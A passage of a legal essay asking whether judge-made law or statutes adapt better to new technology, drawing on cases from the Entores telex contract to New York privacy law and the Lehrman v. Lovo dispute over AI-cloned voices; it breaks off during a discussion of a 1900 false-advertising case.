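# Can judge-made law keep up with new technology better than statutes? The evidence from deceptive commercial practices

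## How judge-made law and statutes change, and which is said to keep up with technology

Common law, also called judge-made or decisional law, consists of rules found in court decisions rather than in an enacted text. A statute is a law that a legislature enacts in fixed words. The United States, England, Australia and Canada all use both, so a business that deceives its customers there may be liable under either. The methods of deception change with technology, and have included a stranger's portrait in an advertisement, a web address that imitates a rival's name, and a cancellation button that customers cannot find. Lawyers disagree about whether common law or statutes adapt to such changes faster and fit them better.

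Most inventions don't require the law to change. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, an Australian comparison of courts and legislatures, Bennett Moses (2003) points out that killing is murder whatever the weapon, and that the newest car is subject to the ordinary rules of the road. Problems arise when a new product or process makes new conduct possible and the existing rules are unclear, no longer serve their purpose, or don't cover the conduct. She suggests that the law's rate of adaptation is the rate at which these problems are resolved.

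### How a court makes law

A court can decide only the disputes that people bring to it, and the parties largely control how much of the matter the judge may decide, as Bray (2025) notes in *The Concept of the Common Law*. The court establishes what happened, applies a rule and gives judgment. Its ruling on the point of law that settles the dispute is the holding. The losing side may appeal, and lower courts must follow the appeal court's decision. A dispute between two companies over one shipment can therefore set the law for everyone who trades by the same means.

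The holding then serves as a precedent, an earlier decision that a later court must or may follow when the relevant facts are alike. Because no two disputes are identical, the later court's main task is to decide which differences matter. The judge extends the rule by analogy if the new case is like the old one, or declines to apply the precedent if a difference matters, a step lawyers call distinguishing. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo asked when he should refuse to follow a precedent that applies, and how he should reach a rule when no precedent does.

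New technology makes both questions harder. The first case about a new device differs from every earlier case at least in involving that device. Bennett Moses observes that an earlier judge's account of which facts were material seldom helps, because that judge could not have had the device in mind.

### Entores: was a telex a letter or a telephone call?

In *Entores Ltd v Miles Far East Corporation* (1955), England's Court of Appeal had to apply existing legal categories to a new technology, telex. A clerk typed a message on a teleprinter, and a machine in another office printed it at once. In September 1954 Entores, an English company, telexed an offer from London to a Dutch company in Amsterdam to buy 100 tons of Japanese cathodes at £239 10s. a ton. The Dutch company, acting for Miles Far East, an American corporation, accepted by telex.

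Entores later alleged a breach and asked the English courts for permission to serve notice of its writ abroad. One ground for permission was that the parties had made the contract in England. So the application depended on where an acceptance took effect when a clerk typed it in Amsterdam and a machine printed it in London.

Under the long-settled rule for letters, an acceptance is complete when the sender puts it in the post box, and the parties make their contract there. That rule would place the contract in Amsterdam, but if telex was more like speech, the contract was made in London. Bennett Moses remarks that telex was instantaneous like the telephone and written like the post, and that a lawyer could have argued well for either analogy. She treats the telephone rule as already established by then, but Lord Justice Denning, who gave the leading judgment, said that no clear rule existed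 for telephone or telex, so he had to build two analogies.

He used three examples. In the first, a man shouts an offer across a river and an aircraft drowns out the reply. There is no contract until the other man repeats his reply and the first man hears it. In the second, a telephone line goes dead in the middle of an acceptance. The speaker will know that the call broke off and must ring back. The third is the telex. If the line fails, the teleprinter motor stops and the sending clerk notices. If the ink fails at the receiving end, the clerk there notices and replies "not receiving". In each example, somebody knows at once that the message has failed and can put it right, unlike when a letter is lost in the post.

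Denning also considered acceptances that are not heard and never repeated. An offeror who misses the words of acceptance and does not ask for them again is bound by the contract, because he is at fault. If neither side is at fault, Denning thought there was no contract. He concluded that an instantaneous acceptance takes effect when and where the offeror receives it. Entores received the acceptance in London, so it could serve its notice.

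The other two judges agreed. Lord Justice Parker, in the extracts reproduced in Australian Contract Law's *Entores v Miles Far East Corp*, explained why the postal rule should not extend to telex. The requirement that an acceptance reach the offeror exists for the offeror's benefit, so he can waive it. For convenience, courts treat him as having done so when he contemplates a reply by post, but two people who are in effect in each other's presence do not need that convenience. The court relied on the reason behind the postal rule and gave no weight to the fact that a telex, like a letter, arrives on paper.

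The Court of Appeal ruled quickly, on 17 May 1955, eight months after the telexes, but it decided only a preliminary point, and only because these two companies had fallen out. The same method could also lead to different answers. Denning noted that American law appeared to treat instantaneous messages like letters, so two countries with a shared legal inheritance had apparently reached opposite rules.

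The scope of the English rule remained unsettled for decades. *Contract by Telex* (1984), a commentary on the later telex case *Brinkibon*, argued that *Entores* applies only where the parties use telex conversationally, which is a ground for distinguishing the precedent in other cases. Extension by analogy also continued, as when an Ontario appeal court applied the ordinary receipt rule to a fax in 1999.

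### How a statute changes, and why its words bind

A statute changes when the legislature passes another one. Someone must draft the bill, find time for it and assemble a majority, and politicians seldom start without pressure from events or an organised group. Between enactments, courts interpret the existing words, and they have read "vehicle" to include motor cars. Judges are guided by the statute's purpose, but they cannot go beyond what its words can mean. A common-law rule, by contrast, has no single authoritative text. Judges state it in different words from case to case, and a later court can always make an exception by distinguishing the case before it from earlier ones.

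Bennett Moses illustrates the difference between statutes and precedents with a hypothetical rule that anyone driving a carriage led by one or more horses who hits a pedestrian must pay for the injury, negligent or not. Suppose the rule was made because carriages had become faster and heavier. If it were in a statute, it would probably not cover cars, because no horse leads them. If it came from a precedent, a court could extend it to cars by analogy, because they pose the same kind of danger to pedestrians.

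Her real example is the Infertility Treatment Act 1995 from the Australian state of Victoria. The Act set rules on who could carry out fertilisation procedures, what counselling patients must have and what records clinics must keep. It defined each procedure as a transfer of an embryo, egg or sperm to "the body of a woman". A doctor who grew an embryo in an artificial womb would make no such transfer, so the entire Act would not apply until Parliament amended it. She thinks better drafting would not solve the problem, because no text can be precise and also cover every future use of a fast-changing technique.

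Her example of an artificial womb is convenient, since nobody had built one. The American Audio Home Recording Act is a real case. Congress set up royalties on digital audio recorders and blank media to compensate copyright owners, but people ended up copying music with ordinary computers, which left the scheme almost irrelevant.

Where a statute and a common-law rule conflict, the statute prevails. When a statute replaces a judge-made rule on the same matter, which is called displacement, the courts can therefore no longer develop that rule. This drawback may take years to appear.

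### The argument for leaving it to the courts

In *Privately Policing Dark Patterns* (2023), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, applies this reasoning to consumer deception. Dark patterns are screen designs that trick or press users into choices they would not otherwise make. Dickinson proposes policing them through state private law. He argues that judges' decisions can "respond quickly to new techniques", draw a flexible line between permissible and impermissible designs, and help state and federal regulators by identifying early the designs that most undermine users' autonomy.

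The law needs a flexible line because persuasion is hard to tell from deception. Making customers click "No, thanks. I don't like saving money" to decline an offer is irritating but probably harmless, whereas a countdown timer for a sale that never ends is a lie. Legislators who ban "dark patterns" as a class have to define the class in advance, but a judge can look at one screen and ask whether it misled the person suing. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), Dickinson criticised California's privacy statutes for their "tech-first structure", which prohibits a category of interface and reaches deception only through that category.

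Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to technology in general. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that has recurred from the printing press to generative AI, and he thinks the legislation is usually a mistake. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that legislators cannot know how people will use a new device or what risks each of them would accept. He adds that the firms with most at stake shape the rules, officials enforce them selectively, and the statutes stay in force after the technology they were written for is obsolete. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call such statutes "sticky" because firms build their business models and compliance departments around them. The two recommend that legislatures, if they must act, attach expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

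Elevators are one of Dickinson's main historical examples. Courts applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care to them. Legislatures added more detailed rules, some of them odd. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

His footnotes, though, allow a more favorable view of the statutes. Some of the statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. The general principles were already in place in 1895, but they did not help a plaintiff in Wisconsin, where a court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. He offers no accident figures that would show which body of law did more for passengers.

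A second difficulty, which matters more for commercial deception, is that Dickinson's list of existing law that already covers dark patterns includes statutes. Along with common-law fraud, he names the Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer protection statutes. These use broad terms such as "unfair or deceptive", and courts and agencies decide case by case what the terms cover. Unlike common-law fraud, they do not require the plaintiff to prove an intent to defraud. In this field, then, his objection applies to statutes that name a technology, while statutes that set a broad standard fit his position.

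The claim that judge-made law changes quickly has less support than the other claims made for it. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts are "imperfect, slow, and sometimes inconsistent", but argue that slowness can be better than locking in a mistake. Bennett Moses calls both litigation and legislation slow, but sees an advantage in the common law because a court can adjust its rule as soon as another dispute arises, while changing a statute requires parliamentary time.

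Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, defends the common law on nearly the opposite ground, that good common law hardly needs to change. He made the argument in "The Static Conception of the Common Law", published in *Change in the Common Law* (1980), an issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies*. In a phrase Dickinson quotes, he calls the importance lawyers attach to changing social conditions as a reason for new doctrine "overstated and quite often mischievous". He gives fraud and duress as examples of law that has stayed constant and should remain so. He argues that people can change their tastes and conduct without a change in the rules, and that they plan better when the rules stay the same.

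Epstein has held to this view for new machines. In *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he would let the rules of the road change with technical innovation but keep the rules of liability as they are. In *Liability Rules in the Internet of Things* (2019), he rejects the expectation that networked devices will need novel legal solutions.

Dickinson relies heavily on Epstein in 2026, but Epstein's static conception is hard to reconcile with Dickinson's own 2023 claim. If judges keep up by responding to new techniques, doctrine should grow as the techniques appear. If Epstein is right, the law is working well when a court recognises a new trick as fraud and decides the case without making a new rule. Decades without a new rule would therefore count against the first account and could support Epstein's, provided that the people harmed by the trick were recovering their losses.

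### What courts do badly

Bennett Moses favours the common law in many circumstances, but she also identifies its weaknesses. The first is that judges must build on existing law. Two members of Australia's High Court wrote in Breen v Williams (1996) that any new doctrine must "fit" within accepted rules and principles, and that changes with no logical or analogical link to them belong to the legislature. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made the same point with the doctrine of consideration, under which a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return. A legislature could abolish the doctrine in a sentence, but a judge who thought it historical nonsense would still have to enforce it.

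Judges also see one dispute at a time, and a rule made for an unusual case can be a bad rule for typical ones. Courts add exceptions slowly, as new disputes arise. A legislature can enact a whole set of rules at once, including exceptions and transitional arrangements.

A court gets its information mainly from the two parties, and others whom the ruling will affect have little chance to present facts or arguments. In technical cases, cross-examination will expose an incompetent or dishonest expert, but it does little to settle an honest disagreement between competent ones. Legislators can draw on risk assessments, cost-benefit studies and their own departments.

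Legislatures, however, hear mostly from people who are organised, and this gives courts an advantage. Bennett Moses gives the example of defamation on the internet. Few people have reason to lobby for compensation before they have been defamed, while every internet provider has reason to lobby against it. In court, the injured person and the provider both have a great deal at stake, and each is likely to hire counsel.

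Courts are worst suited to problems with many interacting variables, which lawyers call polycentric. A design change that prevents one kind of accident may cause another or spoil the product. A lawsuit concentrates on the feature that hurt the plaintiff. A series of such suits can arrive at a good overall design only over a very long time, if at all, whereas a body that sets standards can consider the whole product.

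When a judge makes a new rule, it applies to the parties in the case, who acted before it existed. The clerks in London and Amsterdam, for example, typed their messages when nobody could have told them where the resulting contract would be made. Cardozo, in *Adherence to Precedent*, called the chance of error "a fair risk of the game of life" for a litigant who had trusted a lower court's judgment. Bennett Moses considers statutes fairer, but she thinks critics overstate the problem of retroactivity. A new rule does not reopen disputes already decided, judges often signal a change in passing remarks before they make it, and legislatures sometimes pass retroactive statutes too.

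In deceptive selling, the objection is stronger for some practices than for others. A firm that invents a false deadline can hardly complain of surprise, though one that designs a pushy but truthful screen can, because the flexible boundary that Dickinson values is inherently hard to predict before a court draws it.

### Which lawmaker for which problem

Bennett Moses sorts the ways in which technology unsettles law into five:

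1. It is uncertain whether a rule covers the new conduct. Before an Australian court took up the question in 1986, nobody could be sure whether computer code was a "literary work" in copyright law.
2. The facts that justified a rule change. Landowners were once said to own the air above them up to the heavens, which did no harm until there were balloons. In 1815 an English court refused to treat a board overhanging a garden as a trespass, because a balloonist would then trespass on every field he crossed.
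3. A rule catches new conduct for which it makes little sense, as a restaurant's ban on dogs would catch a newly engineered breed that never bothers anyone.
4. A rule misses new conduct that its purpose would cover. Australia's Parliament added computer programs to the definition of "literary work" in 1984 for this reason.
5. People want an entirely new rule, such as a licence for fertility clinics or a ban on cloning.

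When a judge-made rule has become unclear or ill-fitting, she thinks the legislature should wait to see what the courts do and step in if the results are bad. When the outdated rule is a statute, usually only the legislature can repair it, and replacing one statute with another doesn't make the law less flexible. She also accepts early legislation where uncertainty does serious damage, but thinks people exaggerate this danger. A question that arises often enough to do large-scale harm will reach a court about as soon as a bill could get through Parliament.

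She looks to the legislature for entirely new controls, especially bans. Even then, she wants tort law, which compensates people for civil wrongs, to keep operating in the background, because it is often the only incentive to design carefully when a technology is new.

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed in 1982 that courts treat an old statute as they treat an old precedent, and in effect repeal it once it no longer served its purpose or fitted the surrounding law. A legislature that wanted to keep the statute would have to re-enact it. Under this proposal, judges could have dealt with the carriage statute and the fertility statute themselves. Bennett Moses doubts that judges would take on such a power unless a statute prompted them to.

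She also lists the conditions under which tort law gives too little incentive and legislation becomes more necessary. These include harm spread thinly over a large group, so that few people sue, and defendants with enough bargaining power to contract out of liability on unfair terms. She was writing about dangers to health, safety and the environment, but the description fits a misleading checkout page fairly well. Each customer loses a few dollars, and the company writes the terms under which the customer may complain. But these customers do not lobby legislators either, while the companies do, which by her reasoning is a reason to prefer courts. Her framework therefore gives reasons for both courts and legislation in this field, and only the record of particular practices can show which reasons are stronger.

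That record can be compared from one practice to the next by asking four questions, whether judges or legislators made the rule. The first is how long the law took. Time to first ruling runs from the appearance of a practice to the first judgment on it. Time to settled rule continues until appeal courts apply a rule consistently, which can take far longer, as the telex cases suggest. The second question is what the rule covered and what it missed, and whether it covered honest conduct by accident. The third is whether a firm that wanted to obey could have worked out beforehand what the law required. The fourth is what remedy the injured person got, which may be damages, a refund, an order that the practice stop, or nothing.

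## Selling with someone else's face or voice, 1902 to 2026

Advertisers sometimes use a person's face or voice without permission. New York's highest court refused a remedy for this in 1902, and the legislature enacted one in 1903. Georgia's Supreme Court created a right against it itself in 1905. Both states later had to apply their law to new ways of copying a person, which in New York now include voices cloned by artificial intelligence.

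### The flour poster

In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), Chief Judge Parker summarised the complaint of a young woman, Abigail Roberson. She said a flour company and a box maker had put her portrait on about 25,000 lithographed posters without her consent, with the words "Flour of the Family" above her face. The posters hung in stores, warehouses and saloons, and people who recognised her jeered. She said the shock had put her to bed and she had needed a doctor. She asked for $15,000 and an order to stop the posters.

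The defendants filed a demurrer, an early request to end a lawsuit on the ground that the facts alleged, even if true, break no law. It was the forerunner of today's motion to dismiss. Two lower courts ruled for Roberson. In June 1902 the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed them by four votes to three.

The "right of privacy" that she relied on came from *The Right to Privacy*, a law review article by two Boston lawyers, Warren and Brandeis (1890). They wrote that the common law "in its eternal youth" grows to meet society's new demands. In English cases, judges had relied on property, contract or breach of trust to stop people from publishing private letters, lectures and etchings. Warren and Brandeis argued that these cases really protected the individual's "inviolate personality". They thought the camera had made the older grounds inadequate. As long as a portrait needed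 a sitter, the sitter had a contract with the photographer, but someone photographed secretly had no contract to enforce.

An English case of 1888 had already exposed this gap. A photographer sold a customer's portrait to a stationer for Christmas cards, and the court stopped him because he had implicitly promised to use the negative only to print copies for her. During the argument, the court asked whether someone who took a likeness "on the sly" could exhibit it, and the customer's lawyer conceded that there would be nothing to support a contract.

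Parker went through the same English cases and found that every one rested on property, contract or trust. None of the great commentators had mentioned a right of privacy. He also doubted that a court could confine such a right to advertisements, because the same principle would cover a newspaper photograph, a written description of someone's looks, and even a spoken insult.

Parker worried more about precedent. He wrote that a decision for Roberson would govern all future cases with similar essential facts, and that the resulting mischief "may be almost incalculable". Lawyers who favour judge-made law praise it because courts can extend a holding by analogy, and Parker refused to rule for Roberson for that reason. He said a legislature could forbid the use of a person's name or picture in advertising, and the ban would apply only to the cases it provided for. He left open a claim for libel,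 the publication of something that damages a reputation, but Roberson had not alleged that the picture ridiculed her.

Judge Gray, dissenting with two colleagues, gave more weight to the change in technology. He described instantaneous photography as "a modern invention" that could capture people against their will. He wrote that everyone would have conceded Roberson's right if she had sat for the photograph. The law already let writers stop others from publishing their letters, and he thought she should have the same control over the commercial use of her face.

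The decision caused a public outcry, and the legislature acted at its next session. The 1903 statute, quoted in Rosenthal and Werbin's account of New York privacy law, made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's "name, portrait or picture" for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue. These provisions are now sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. The legislature had followed Parker's suggestion closely. It limited the rule to advertising and trade, which avoided the boundary problem that had troubled him.

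### The insurance advertisement

Paolo Pavesich, an artist in Atlanta, found his photograph in the *Atlanta Constitution* beside one of a sickly, badly dressed man, according to the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). The caption over Pavesich read "Do it now. The man who did." A first-person testimonial below it described the policies he had supposedly bought and the dividends they paid. He had never held a policy with the company, whose agent had obtained the negative from a photographer. Pavesich sued for $25,000. A city court dismissed his claim in 1904, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in March 1905.

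Justice Cobb, who wrote the opinion, conceded that no court before 1890 had expressly recognised a right of privacy. He distinguished a case "new in principle", in which a court has no authority to give a remedy, from a case "new only in instance", in which it applies a recognised principle to new facts. He placed Pavesich's claim in the second group, so he had to find a recognised principle that covered it.

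He assembled one from several sources. Roman law had punished people for following an honest woman in the street or shouting until a crowd gathered round someone. English law had punished eavesdroppers, and courts had ordered businesses to stop making noise that disturbed their neighbours. The state and federal constitutions protected liberty, which he thought included staying out of public sight. He answered the objection about endless litigation by saying that many rights have uncertain edges, and that judges and juries deal with those cases as they arise.

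Cobb agreed with Parker about what the earlier cases had held but drew a different conclusion from them. He thought the New York majority had unconsciously yielded to the conservatism judges feel when faced with something new. He observed that earlier judges had avoided announcing a new right by straining property and contract law to cover new kinds of facts. He then adopted Gray's dissent at length, including the passage on instantaneous photography.

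Pavesich had an easier case than Roberson, because the advertisement attributed false words to him. The Georgia court held that this was also a libel, so existing law alone could have given him a remedy. But Cobb's ruling on privacy was broad enough to have covered Roberson. He held that using a person's picture in an advertisement without consent was a wrong in itself, and that the victim did not have to prove a specific financial loss. The Georgia judges also had an advantage over Parker, because by 1905 they could read the many articles criticising or defending the New York decision, one of which said that it "shocks and wounds the ordinary sense of justice".

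New York's statute came about twelve years after Warren and Brandeis's article, and Georgia's judge-made right about fourteen years after it. The legislature acted first, but only after a court had refused to recognize such a right. Trial judges had been much faster than either. In June 1890 an actress asked a New York court to stop the use of a photograph that a man had secretly taken by flashlight from a theatre box. He did not appear in court, and the court granted a permanent injunction. In 1893 another New York judge stopped a newspaper from using someone's picture in a popularity contest. These early rulings did not survive the decision of 1902.

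### Dead celebrities and imitated voices

Georgia's courts later extended their right to cover the dead, 38 years before New York's legislature did. In 1982, after Martin Luther King Jr.'s heirs objected to a company's sale of plastic busts of him, Georgia's Supreme Court ruled for his estate. It held that the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of his or her identity, survives death. New York's statute then protected only the living. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, the governor signed a law covering the dead on 30 November 2020. Its protection lasts for 40 years after death. A legislature can choose such a number, but a court would struggle to derive one from precedent.

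Imitated voices exposed another gap in New York's 1903 statute, because the words "portrait or picture" could not easily cover a sound. In 1973 the actress Shirley Booth lost in a New York federal court over a detergent commercial that imitated the voice she used as the television maid Hazel. Look-alikes were easier to cover. In 1984 a New York trial judge readily treated Christian Dior's photograph of a secretary who resembled Jacqueline Onassis as a "portrait or picture" of Onassis. The legislature added "voice" to the statute in 1995, 22 years after Booth lost.

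California had both a statute and a common-law right, and Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988) tested them together. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler's recording as closely as possible. Many listeners thought they were hearing Midler.

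California's statute barred advertisers from using a person's "voice" or "likeness" without consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the statute did not cover Midler's claim, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the statute left other remedies in place, so the court turned to the common law. It had rejected a similar claim by Nancy Sinatra in 1970, but it distinguished that case because she had based her claim on her association with a song. The court held that sellers commit a wrong in California if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

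The next case shows that companies can know about such a precedent and still misjudge its reach. A few months after the ruling, an agency working for Frito-Lay recorded a radio commercial for Doritos in which a singer imitated the gravelly voice of Tom Waits, who was known to refuse all advertising. The agency's lawyer warned that the recent case law created a high risk of a lawsuit, but he expected the agency to win on the ground that nobody owns a musical style. Frito-Lay chose the imitation over a safer version after the agency promised to cover any liability. In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in damages for the use of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages.

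The Ninth Circuit went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). A Samsung advertisement for video recorders, set in the future, showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game-show board. Viewers would have recognised it as a joke about Vanna White, who turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*. The court held that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the statute. But it allowed her common-law claim, reasoning that advertisers would otherwise find endless ways to exploit celebrities without using their names or faces. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

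When the full court declined to reconsider the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented with two colleagues. He complained that the ruling barred advertisers from merely reminding the public of a celebrity. Copyright has limits that let later creators borrow ideas and make parodies, but the new right had none. "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," he wrote. Parker had predicted in 1902 that courts would be unable to confine the right to a person's likeness. His example, a suit over an insult, has not come true, but the ruling on the robot in the wig supports part of his prediction. The statute's list of protected attributes would have stopped White's claim, but the common law had no such list.

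### Two actors and their cloned voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, which makes text-to-speech software. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Judge Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss, so he had to take the actors' account as true.

In 2019 an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, a website for freelance work, paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2020 another paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes only". Both buyers worked for Lovo, and one was allegedly a founder. In July 2023 the two actors listened to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes and heard Lehrman's voice reading words he had never recorded. They found that Lovo was selling clones of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". They sued in May 2024, and Oetken ruled in July 2025.

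| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages on Fiverr plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| False association, under the federal trademark statute | Dismissed | The voices were what the actors sold and did not work as a brand |
| False advertising, under the same statute | Dismissed | Lovo marketed the clones as clones, and the statute does not cover false claims about licences |
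| Copyright in a recording of Sage that Lovo played to investors | Survived | Her terms of sale did not allow promotional use |
| Copyright, for training the AI on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, for the clones' output and customers' use of it | Dismissed | Federal law allows new recordings that imitate a sound |
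| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | "Voice" covers a digital clone |
| New York's consumer protection statute | Survived in part | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The actors showed no loss of the kind fraud law compensates, and the claim repeated the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment and conversion | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |
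| Unfair competition | Dismissed | It amounted to a common-law publicity claim, which New York does not recognise |

Contract was the only common-law claim to survive. The fraud claim is the more surprising failure, since Lovo had allegedly lied to both actors about why it wanted the recordings. Under New York's judge-made rule, fraud victims can recover what they lost but not profits they might otherwise have made. A second rule treats a false promise about the contract's own terms as only a breach of contract. The claim failed under these two rules for reasons unrelated to the technology, although Dickinson lists fraud among the existing laws that can deal with new forms of deception.

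On trademark, Oetken compared the actors with Babe Ruth, whose daughters lost a suit over his photographs in a baseball calendar. The pictures showed what the calendar contained, not who had made it. Oetken also worried about honest newcomers who happened to sound like Lehrman. Trademark law does not require proof of intent, so a broad ruling could let established actors sue such newcomers. His caution resembles Kozinski's, and in this case the wording of the statute gave him a basis for limiting his ruling.

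### How the 1903 statute came to cover AI

Lovo mainly argued that the legislature had covered digital replicas in its law on dead performers but had said nothing about replicas of the living. Many lawyers would have taken that argument seriously. HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), written six months before the ruling, noted that the statute did not expressly prohibit replicas of living people's voices. It also quoted the US Copyright Office's view that publicity laws are often "written too narrowly" for digital replicas.

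Oetken rejected the argument after reviewing how New York's courts had interpreted the old words. In 1913, in a case about a film in which an actor played a ship's wireless operator, the Court of Appeals held that a "picture" was any representation of a person. Later courts accepted drawings and cartoons if the person was recognisable. In 2018 the Court of Appeals held, in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video game, that a computer-generated figure could be a "portrait", though Lohan lost because the character did not look enough like her. Oetken reasoned that the legislature had no need to mention digital images of living people when it added protection for the dead, because the courts had already brought such images within the statute.

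He then applied the same reasoning to sound. The statute protects identity, he reasoned, and "voice" does not refer to any particular medium or device. The court in Lohan's case had also said that general words in a statute "encompass future developments and technological advancements". He warned that excluding clones would let companies take people's identities without restraint, and that AI made the threat worse because a company could use a short recording to create a voice that would say anything, indefinitely. Lovo could not avoid the statute by giving the clones invented names.

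The time limit was a harder obstacle. New York allows one year from first publication to sue under section 51, and Lovo had publicised much of the material more than a year before the actors sued. But courts had long held that a new publication restarts that period, a rule they developed for new editions of printed works. Oetken thought the rule plausibly applied because the software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices, so the statutory claim survived.

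The ruling is good evidence against the simple claim that statutes are rigid. The carriage rule that Bennett Moses imagined failed to cover cars because it specified horses, whereas the New York statute specified what an advertiser takes from a person and left open how it is taken. Judges then developed the statute's words case by case for more than a century, much as they develop a common-law rule. But the legislature also amended the statute. If it had not added "voice" in 1995, Oetken would have had to interpret "portrait or picture" to include a voice. The annotated text *Right of privacy* (2024) records that the legislature also added "likeness, or voice" to section 50, the criminal provision, with effect from 20 April 2024. The actors sued less than a month later.

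The federal Copyright Act points the other way. It expressly gives the owner of a sound recording no right over later recordings that "imitate or simulate" its sounds. That wording protected human impersonators and cover bands long before anyone could clone a voice. Oetken applied it to AI and found that it allowed no exception.

Judges made the most rigid rule in the case, which is that New York has no common-law right of privacy or publicity. The Court of Appeals refused to create one in 1902 and has never reversed itself. It had less reason to do so after 1903, because the statute covered the worst abuses. The statute's displacement of common-law claims has kept the rule in place, and it also defeated the actors' claims for unjust enrichment and conversion.

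In 1988 the Ninth Circuit read the word "voice" in California's statute to mean only the person's actual voice. Oetken read the same word in New York's statute to include a copy. The facts differed, because Lovo built its clones from the actors' own recordings while Ford hired another singer. The availability of other remedies may also have mattered. The judges in Midler's case could read the statute narrowly and still give her a remedy under the common law, but a narrow reading in New York would have left the actors without any publicity claim.

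This ruling came nearly six years after the first recordings and two years after the actors found out. A settled rule will take longer, because Oetken is a federal trial judge interpreting state law at an early stage of a lawsuit, and New York's state courts do not have to follow him.

### New statutes and new suits

Legislatures have not waited for that process. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice and defines "voice" to include a simulation. This settles in Tennessee the question that Oetken had to answer by interpretation. The act also makes companies liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. That provision may be easy to avoid, because a company that offers hundreds of voices could argue that its software's primary purpose is to turn text into speech.

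New York has added narrower rules. Since January 2025, a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica has been unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A second law, signed in December 2025 and in effect since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-generated figure that looks human but does not resemble any identifiable performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Courts could hardly have developed this disclosure rule from cases like Roberson's, because an invented face is nobody's likeness and so nobody could sue over its use.

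Members of Congress introduced the NO FAKES bill in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025, but neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year. The 2025 version would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorised ones after notice. It would also override many state-law claims about digital replicas nationwide, while preserving state law that existed on 2 January 2025. State judges would then have less room to develop rules for later techniques.

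People still sue under the older law. In 2023 a federal judge in Los Angeles let Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, proceed under California's statute against the maker of Reface, an app that swaps users' faces into pictures of celebrities. In January 2026 David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in California. He alleged that the male voice in its NotebookLM software, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, copied his. Google said the voice came from a professional actor it had paid. If that is right, Greene's case resembles Midler's, and he would have to show that Google set out to imitate him.

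## A statute in broad words: the FTC Act from false advertising to subscription traps

New York's 1903 statute covered only one wrong, using a person's identity to sell things. In 1914 Congress prohibited "unfair methods of competition" of every kind and created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce the ban. By then, judges had refused even to stop a seller from plainly lying about what a product was made of.

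### The zinc washboard

In *American Washboard Co. v. Saginaw Mfg. Co.* (1900), the American Washboard Company alleged that it made washboards with an aluminium rubbing face, stamped "Aluminum", and expected to remain the only maker because it had contracted for all the suitable aluminium sheet produced in the United States. It alleged that the Saginaw Manufacturing Company sold boards of about the same size and shape, also stamped "Aluminum", but with zinc faces. American Washboard sought an injunction and an account of Saginaw's profits. The lower court dismissed the case on a demurrer, and the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Michigan and neighbouring states, agreed.

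American Washboard could not claim "Aluminum" as a trademark, because nobody can monopolise a word that only describes a product's material. It therefore relied on the law of unfair competition, which at the time meant passing off, the common-law wrong of presenting one's goods as another's. Judge Day accepted that, on the facts alleged, Saginaw was deceiving the public. But American Washboard did not allege that buyers mistook Saginaw's boards for American Washboard's. In Day's view, a private suit protected only the plaintiff's property, here its trade reputation, and lying about the metal, though "doubtless morally wrong", did not take any of that property.

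Fraud law did not help either. A fraud claim belongs to the person who believed the lie and lost money as a result. American Washboard never believed that Saginaw's boards were aluminium, so it had no claim. The households that were deceived had each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Day also feared a flood of litigation. If an honest maker could sue over any false description, every haberdasher in Ireland could sue an American shop that mislabelled its linen. He noted that many goods sold as wool were widely suspected of containing other materials, and doubted that a dealer in pure wool could ask a court to shut down the rivals who sold them. The remedy, he wrote, "must come from the legislature, and not from the courts". Parker gave much the same reasons two years later when he rejected Abigail Roberson's claim.

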